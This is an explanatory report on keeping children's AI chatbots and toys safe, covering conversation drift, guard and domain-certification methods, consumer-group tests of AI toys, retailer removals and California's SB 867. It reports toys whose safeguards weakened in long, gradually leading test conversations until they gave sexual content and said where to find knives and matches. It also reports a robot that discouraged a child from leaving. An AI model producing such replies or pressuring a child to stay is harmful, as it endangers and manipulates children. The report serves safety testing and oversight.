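Drift can also raise the rate of unsafe replies as a conversation goes on. Suppose a chatbot's rate starts at one in 1,000 and rises steadily by another one in 1,000 every ten replies. Testers who look only at the first few replies would measure about one in 1,000. For a child who talks for 200 replies, the formula would then give an 18% chance of an unsafe reply, when the real chance is about 89%.

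Those numbers are invented, and there is little evidence on how fast real chatbots get worse. In Arif and colleagues' five-turn conversations, the worst later reply averaged up to 0.96 points (out of 5) below the first, depending on the model, though mostly because of stock refusals. Many tests can't detect drift. *CAREBench* (2026), which covers grooming and emotional dependence among other risks, uses single messages, and its authors acknowledge that this leaves out risks that emerge gradually.

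A filter that reads only the latest exchange can also miss risks that came up earlier in the conversation. In *SaplingGuard*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 276 three-turn dialogues they wrote for teenagers, on subjects including body image, pressure at school and family conflict. Each dialogue starts harmlessly, introduces a risk in the second turn and ends with a question that invites the model to endorse it. Nine models gave harmful replies 17.10% of the time. Tan and colleagues' guard, which checks the conversation against 36 kinds of risk and rewrites the user's message before the model reads it, reduced this to 5.27%.

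The guard keeps a list of the risks that have come up, so it can recognise a short follow-up question that would look innocent alone. This list is a kind of state, although a language model decides what goes into it. The guard also keeps a profile of the user's age, family circumstances, personality and current mood. Parents who want an app to store as little as possible about their child may not like this profile. Tan and colleagues leave the wider balance between safety and usefulness to later work, so it isn't clear how many harmless messages the guard would change.

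### Domain certification

A filter's measured error rate applies only to messages like the ones in the test. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on text outside the chatbot's subject, which they call its domain. This limit holds for every possible message.

Their method uses a large model, L, to write the replies and a much smaller guide model, G, trained only on text inside the domain. A guide for the story app might be trained only on approved animal stories. It would give a sentence about a fox a fairly high probability and a sentence about tax fraud an extremely low one.

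Let *x* be the user's message, *y* a reply and *N* the number of tokens in *y*. The program has the large model write a reply and accepts it only if

log₂ ( L(*y* | *x*) / G(*y*) ) ≤ *k* × *N*

where *k* is a threshold that the developer chooses. If the reply fails, the large model tries again, up to *T* times in all. If every attempt fails, the user gets a message saying that the system abstains.

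The rule compares how likely each model is to produce the same text. Suppose the large model gives each token of a ten-token reply a probability of 0.1. If the guide gives each token 0.05, the ratio is 2 per token, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. If the guide gives each token 0.01, the ratio is 10 and the logarithm is about 3.3. With *k* = 2, the program accepts the reply in the first case and rejects it in the second. The threshold grows with *N* because the ratios multiply across tokens, and long replies would otherwise fail because of their length alone.

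The bound follows in two steps. The program can return *y* only if *y* passes the test, and then L(*y* | *x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) × G(*y*). So in any single attempt, the chance that the model writes *y* and the program accepts it is no higher than that. With up to *T* attempts, the chance is at most *T* times as high. If M is the complete system, then for every message *x*

M(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *T* × G(*y*)

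For the rejected reply in the example, with one attempt, the bound is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. The right-hand side doesn't contain *x* because the guide never uses the user's message. Nothing a child types can therefore raise the bound, which no ordinary filter can guarantee.

Emde and colleagues tried this on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science and medical questions. The guides had between 34 and 184 million parameters, and the large models had 2 or 8 billion. The researchers set the threshold so that the program would wrongly reject 10% of texts inside the domain. In all three cases, 95% of texts outside it had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical case, the bound for the typical outside text was about 10²⁴ times lower than the probability the large model alone gave it.

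The bound for a whole domain is the worst bound among the unwanted texts. In the medical test, lowering this bound to 10⁻⁵ with a single attempt meant rejecting 15% of good texts. The system's score on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, fell from 73.4% to 66.7% at this bound and to 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

At a 15% rejection rate, a child would get the abstention message about three times over 22 replies, and only one conversation in 35 would have none. Emde and colleagues found that allowing more attempts raised acceptance greatly while loosening the bound only a little. But each extra attempt makes the child wait longer.

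Another limitation is that the proof bounds the chance of each unwanted text separately, while a parent wants to know the chance of *any* unwanted text. Bounding that chance would mean adding the bounds for all unwanted texts, and there are far too many to add up. If there were a trillion unwanted replies, each with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the sum would be 100, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues therefore rely on a sample to assess the domain as a whole. In the medical case, the sample was a set of general-knowledge questions and answers, and its worst bound may not be the worst overall.

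Their example of a service that handles ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year, has the same difficulty. They suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for an owner who can accept one unwanted reply a year. That limit is right for one particular text, but applied to each of 1,000 unwanted texts, it would allow up to 315 unwanted replies a year.

Emde and colleagues' method keeps a model from writing about other subjects, but on its own it doesn't prevent harmful text within the domain, which is the bigger gap for children's chatbots. Training a guide on animal stories doesn't teach it to reject one in which a wolf eats a grandmother. Emde and colleagues also acknowledge that a small guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so "You can stroke a wild fox" could pass as easily as "You can't stroke a wild fox".

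The proof is possible because the guide does not see the user's message, but this also causes mistakes. In Emde and colleagues' example, a tax chatbot may answer "Once a year," which is fine if the user asked how often a tax report is due, but not if they asked how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training the large model to repeat the subject in its answer so that the guide can detect the problem. Rasa similarly advises writing answers that make sense on their own.

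The method suits a chatbot on a narrow subject, such as a quiz about planets. A developer could gather plenty of text about planets and wouldn't lose much by rejecting replies about anything else. But children don't keep to one subject. If a girl tells the planet quiz that somebody at home is hurting her, a good reply would be outside the domain, and the program would probably reject it. She would see the abstention message instead, so the developer should write that message with a child like her in mind.

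## AI toys in consumer tests, 2025 and 2026

People who buy an AI toy can't read its table of states or look up how often its filters fail, so most public evidence about these toys comes from people who bought a few and talked to them. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has published a yearly report on unsafe toys for four decades, has run such tests repeatedly since 2025.

### How PIRG tests a toy

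*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes PIRG's first tests of toys with AI chatbots. The testers bought four toys for under $200 each. Curio's Grok is a stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12, unrelated to the chatbot of the same name. FoloToy's Kumma is a teddy bear with no stated age range, and Miko 3 is a small robot with a screen, for ages 5 to 10. The fourth, Robot MINI, couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to be tested.

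Adult researchers asked each toy where to find dangerous objects, brought up mature topics and told it they had to leave. They asked some questions at the start of a conversation and again later in a longer one lasting ten minutes to an hour. No children took part, but specialists in developmental psychology approved the approach.

Asking the same question early and late in a conversation is a simple way to look for drift, which single-message tests can't detect. But the researchers also approached adult subjects gradually in the long conversations. If a toy fails after forty minutes, the cause may be the length of the conversation or the leading questions. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child is less likely to ask such questions.

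The toys also gave different answers to the same question on different occasions, and Murray and colleagues present their results as a sample, without failure rates. A toy that gives a dangerous answer one time in ten would still give three safe answers in a row 73% of the time. A good answer is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, which proves that the toy can fail. Curio's Grok, for example, wouldn't tell PIRG's researchers where to find knives, but a friend of a *New York Times* reporter got another Curio toy to do so by pressing it harder.

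### Kumma, the bunny and the panda

At the start of a conversation, all three working toys mostly avoided mature topics. Kumma did the worst even then, telling the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult.

Kumma's answers got much worse in longer conversations. After a conversation that covered Peppa Pig and ideas for a date, a researcher mentioned one sexual term, and the bear explained it and asked what the user might enjoy. In other conversations it went into explicit detail and raised sexual subjects that the researcher hadn't mentioned, which leading questions can't fully explain. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI had acknowledged a few months earlier that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

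FoloToy paused sales and OpenAI suspended the toymaker, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). The National (2025) reported that FoloToy then made changes after an internal audit.

PIRG published a second round of tests, *AI Comes to Playtime*, in December 2025. Around then, PIRG and NBC News tested toys including Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, a plastic rabbit marketed for children as young as 3. Particle.news' *Expanded Tests Find AI Toys Deliver Sexual Content, Dangerous Instructions* describes how the rabbit moved from child-friendly chatter to sexual subjects in extended conversations. Miriat's Miiloo toy gave detailed instructions for using knives and matches. Alilo told NBC News that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review".

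PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report, and the bunny failed again. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), it gave sexually explicit answers and explained where to find bleach, knives, batteries and plastic bags. GoLabs' AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Both toys' safeguards became less reliable as the conversations went on, but Kumma now cut off unsuitable conversations, even long ones.

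| Toy | 2025 tests | 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Turned to sexual subjects in long conversations | Did so again, and said where to find dangerous items |
| GoLabs AI Panda | Not tested | Sexually explicit answers, places to find knives, how to light a match |
| FoloToy Kumma | Very explicit in long conversations, and said where to find knives, pills and matches | Cut off unsuitable conversations, including long ones |
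| Miko 3 | Said where to find matches and plastic bags, and sometimes resisted a goodbye | Resisted goodbyes less often, and owners could turn the chatbot off |
| Curio Grok | Said where to find plastic bags, but kept its limits in long conversations | Listened to nearby talk whenever it was on |
| Ropet Kamomo | Not tested | Listened whenever it was on, and took unexpected photos |

Alilo and FoloToy both promised to do better after bad publicity, but a year later only FoloToy's Kumma had clearly improved. Buyers couldn't have predicted this from the companies' promises. PIRG wrote of Alilo's bunny that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient". Kumma's result is encouraging, but it comes from one group's conversations with one version of the software, and FoloToy could change the model again at any time.

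### Why Miko 3 and Grok held up better

Miko 3 did well in long conversations in 2025 because it usually retained nothing from one message to the next. When a researcher told the robot that his favourite colour was blue and then asked what his favourite colour was, it couldn't answer. A separate "Let's Chat" mode retained information, but only for a few messages.

A model that receives only the latest message can't drift over a long conversation. Any developer can get the same protection by deleting the history in code, as the worked example suggested, but the toy then can't talk with a child about anything for long. Deleting the history also doesn't prevent a bad answer to a single question. With its user's age set to 5, Miko 3 said matches might be "in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace".

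Miko 3's speech recognition sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game meant for players 17 and over, and the toy started talking about the game. The telephone lines had the same mishearing problem, but they used confirmation questions and Miko 3 did not. A state layer would have treated the misheard words as a normal request.

Grok kept to its limits even in long conversations, but the limits were sometimes strange. With the user's age set to 5, it discussed the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, then refused to talk about weapons in the same story. It apparently detected the word or subject "weapons" rather than violence in general, as one would expect from a narrow filter.

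### Tests with other questions

PIRG tests for answers that nearly any parent would reject. Common Sense Media covered a wider range of content in its tests of Miko 3, Grem and Bondu, all of which had safeguards for sensitive subjects. Its figure of 27% unsuitable outputs, cited in the introduction, is for all three toys together, so it doesn't contradict PIRG's finding that Miko 3 was one of the more careful toys. Klein (2026) reports in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* that Common Sense Media advised against such toys for children under 5 and urged "extreme caution" for ages 6 to 13.

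Unlike these two groups, Cambridge researchers watched children play, in the project with the toy Gabbo described earlier, and they found different faults. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the toys misunderstood children, were poor at pretend play and reacted inappropriately to their emotions, though they might support language development. A toy could pass every question on PIRG's list and still respond cheerfully when a four-year-old is sad. A toy could also fail many of those questions and still respond well to a three-year-old, since children that age don't ask about most of the subjects on which Kumma failed.

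PIRG also tested how the toys reacted to a goodbye. In 2025, Miko 3 said "I would feel very sad" when asked how it would feel if the user left. When a researcher wanted to play with friends instead, it started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether the video was meant to keep children from leaving. Discouraging a child from leaving is one of the easier faults to fix with a state layer. Once a classifier has recognised a goodbye, the code can play a short pre-written line and stop, without having the model generate a reply.

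### What the makers disclose

No published result shows whether any of these toys uses finite-state dialogue control. Murray and colleagues looked for what each maker disclosed about its system in 2025 and found mostly the names of models and suppliers.

FoloToy was the most open about its model. Its bear, Kumma, used GPT-4o by default, and owners could choose another model on a website. When the researchers switched to a Mistral model, the bear gave them an especially detailed account of how to light a match. If a parent changed the model, the test results for the default would therefore no longer apply.

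Curio's privacy policy listed OpenAI and Perplexity AI among the companies that might receive a child's data, but didn't specify which models the toys used. Miko was even less specific, stating on its website only that a different robot, Miko Mini, ran "GPT", while a Google case study seemed to imply that Gemini helped with the safeguards. OpenAI was the likely supplier for Alilo's bunny, but in December 2025 it was still checking whether the toy used its models, according to Harding (2025), in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

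AI companies ask toymakers for little information. In its March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, PIRG found more than 20 toys that ran on OpenAI's models. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG's researchers also built their own teddy-bear chatbots in about 15 minutes. The major AI companies required only an email address and a credit card. OpenAI requires developers to keep minors safe and offers them tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether toymakers had to use the tools.

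Outside testers can only guess at a toy's design from its behaviour. Miko 3 often deflected questions with the sentence "I think a grown-up could help explain it better." The repetition suggests a scripted line, but a model told to use that sentence would produce it too. Kumma now tends to cut off conversations, which could be due to a classifier that triggers a final state or to a better model with a stricter instruction. The difference matters to buyers because a final state reliably ends the conversation once triggered, while a model instructed to end conversations may not do so every time.

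If a maker claimed that its bear never tells a story before a parent approves it, testers could disprove the claim by finding one unapproved story, but they couldn't prove it by testing alone. Proof would require the table of states and evidence that the toy's code follows it. Clients of the old telephone systems could ask for both, but toy buyers can't.

### Settings that did not work

Some of the failures had little to do with the model's text. Miko advertised screen-time limits as part of a $14.99 monthly subscription. Murray and colleagues subscribed, then set a daily limit of 30 minutes and a break reminder every 15 minutes. The robot gave no reminders and didn't switch off, because the limits applied only to the children's area of the phone app. Miko's weekly report for parents also showed only 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour.

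A timer is one of the simplest guarantees in the worked example, but Miko's program enforced its timer in the wrong place. A person with a clock found the error in an afternoon. A proof about the design would have revealed it only if the proof covered the connection between the app and the robot.

Ropet's pet had a similar fault in 2026. Its maker claims that the Minor Mode setting stops the toy from taking new photos, but Daily Voice reports that the toy photographed a PIRG researcher with the mode on. Limits on actions should be easier to guarantee than good replies, but someone still has to check that they work in the toy as sold.

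In 2025, none of the three working toys could alert a parent when a sensitive subject came up, and parents couldn't switch any of them off remotely. Curio did give parents a transcript of every conversation. PIRG advised parents to try a toy for at least an hour before giving it to a child, since 15 minutes is too short to see safeguards weaken.

### Retailers withdraw the toys

On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children under 16 until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, so PIRG's seven toys are a small part of the market. Many of the toys on Amazon were promoted for children as young as 3 but listed with an age setting of 16 to 18.

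Amazon removed a number of AI toys within about ten days. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs and Alilo among the brands affected, based on information from the campaign group Fairplay. Brands now need Amazon's approval to sell AI toys on its site and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) compares the new screening to what Amazon might usually require for fire extinguishers and life jackets. Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements. According to Fairplay, eBay had not followed Amazon.

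The removals didn't separate good toys from bad ones. They included Miko's robots as well as Alilo's bunny, although Miko points out that PIRG's 2026 report named it as the platform with the most consistent safeguards. PIRG compared seven toys, several of which did badly, so the ranking doesn't establish that Miko 3 is safe. Miko also cites its own benchmark, on which it beats leading general-purpose models, but parents can't check the result. An approval process could in principle distinguish between such products, but Fairplay's Rachel Franz complained that it was unclear how Amazon would decide. A maker therefore doesn't know whether a well-designed state layer would help its toy get approved.

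CapRadio (2026) reported that Curio has expressed support for clearer industry standards and "independent evaluation". An evaluator with access to the code could check much more than PIRG can with a shop-bought toy.

### Would a state layer satisfy California's law?

California's SB 867 became law on 10 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the enacted text reproduced by the legislation tracker GovBuddy, the law bans making or selling "any toy that includes a companion chatbot" and expires on 1 January 2031. It applies to toys for children under 16, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The bill originally covered ages 12 and under, which is also the limit for children's products in American safety rules.

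The outcome under this text depends only on whether a toy includes a companion chatbot, so there is no standard for a state layer to meet. If the toy includes one of these chatbots, neither a proof about the order of its states nor a perfect score from PIRG would make a difference.

A state layer might still keep a product outside the definition. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill prohibiting sale of toys with companion chatbots (SB 867)* (2026) summarises the definition in the original bill as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in natural language and meets social needs through human-like features and lasting relationships. CalMatters' summary of the final law, given in the introduction, is similar.

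Controlling the order of a conversation changes none of this. A toy bear built like ChaCha would go through five phases in a permitted order, but its replies would still be adaptive and human-like. ChaCha is designed to get children to talk about their feelings, which is close to meeting a social need.

A better argument is that code can delete everything at the end of each session, and a toy that keeps no memory between sessions is less able to sustain a relationship. A court might still disagree if the box promised a "best friend", or if the child came back every day to a toy that greeted her warmly. The law isn't in force yet, so no court has ruled on it.

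Using only authored lines wouldn't clearly exempt a toy from the definition either. Hello Barbie adapted its lines to what a child said and could bring up her answers weeks later. If its keyword matching counts as AI, the definition might cover the doll even though people had approved every sentence it spoke, but not a toy that generates replies and has no memory. That result would make sense for a law meant to address attachment, which was one of the lawmakers' concerns, because a child can become attached to a doll that plays only approved lines. It would be strange for a law meant to prevent bad replies.

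SB 867 builds on SB 243, a 2025 law that imposes duties on operators of companion chatbots, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. SB 243 exempts video game chatbots that can discuss only the game and can't talk about subjects such as self-harm or sex. Even if a toymaker could use that exemption, a state layer alone wouldn't be enough to qualify, because the exemption requires something close to a guarantee about what the chatbot can say. A toy that only picks replies from a reviewed list could meet that condition, but one that generates replies would have to rely on filters that sometimes fail.

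The law may also reach products that few people would call toys. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objected that an earlier version, which applied to toys for children under 18, could cover tutoring tools that teach through play. The final age limit is lower, but the same question would arise if a company sold a robot like the one at the summer camp. Mistakes could be expensive, because the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), on the February 2026 version, expected civil suits for injunctions, damages and legal fees.

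New York followed on 24 November 2026 with a five-year pause on certain chatbot toys for children 12 and under, starting on 22 February 2027. Padilla described California's pause as time to get the protections right. The Reason Foundation objects that California's pause only postpones the problem, since lawmakers will still have to decide in 2031 what a safe toy is. Lawmakers could then require features that code can enforce, such as a limit on session length, and have inspectors test the limit on the toy itself, as PIRG did with Miko's timer.
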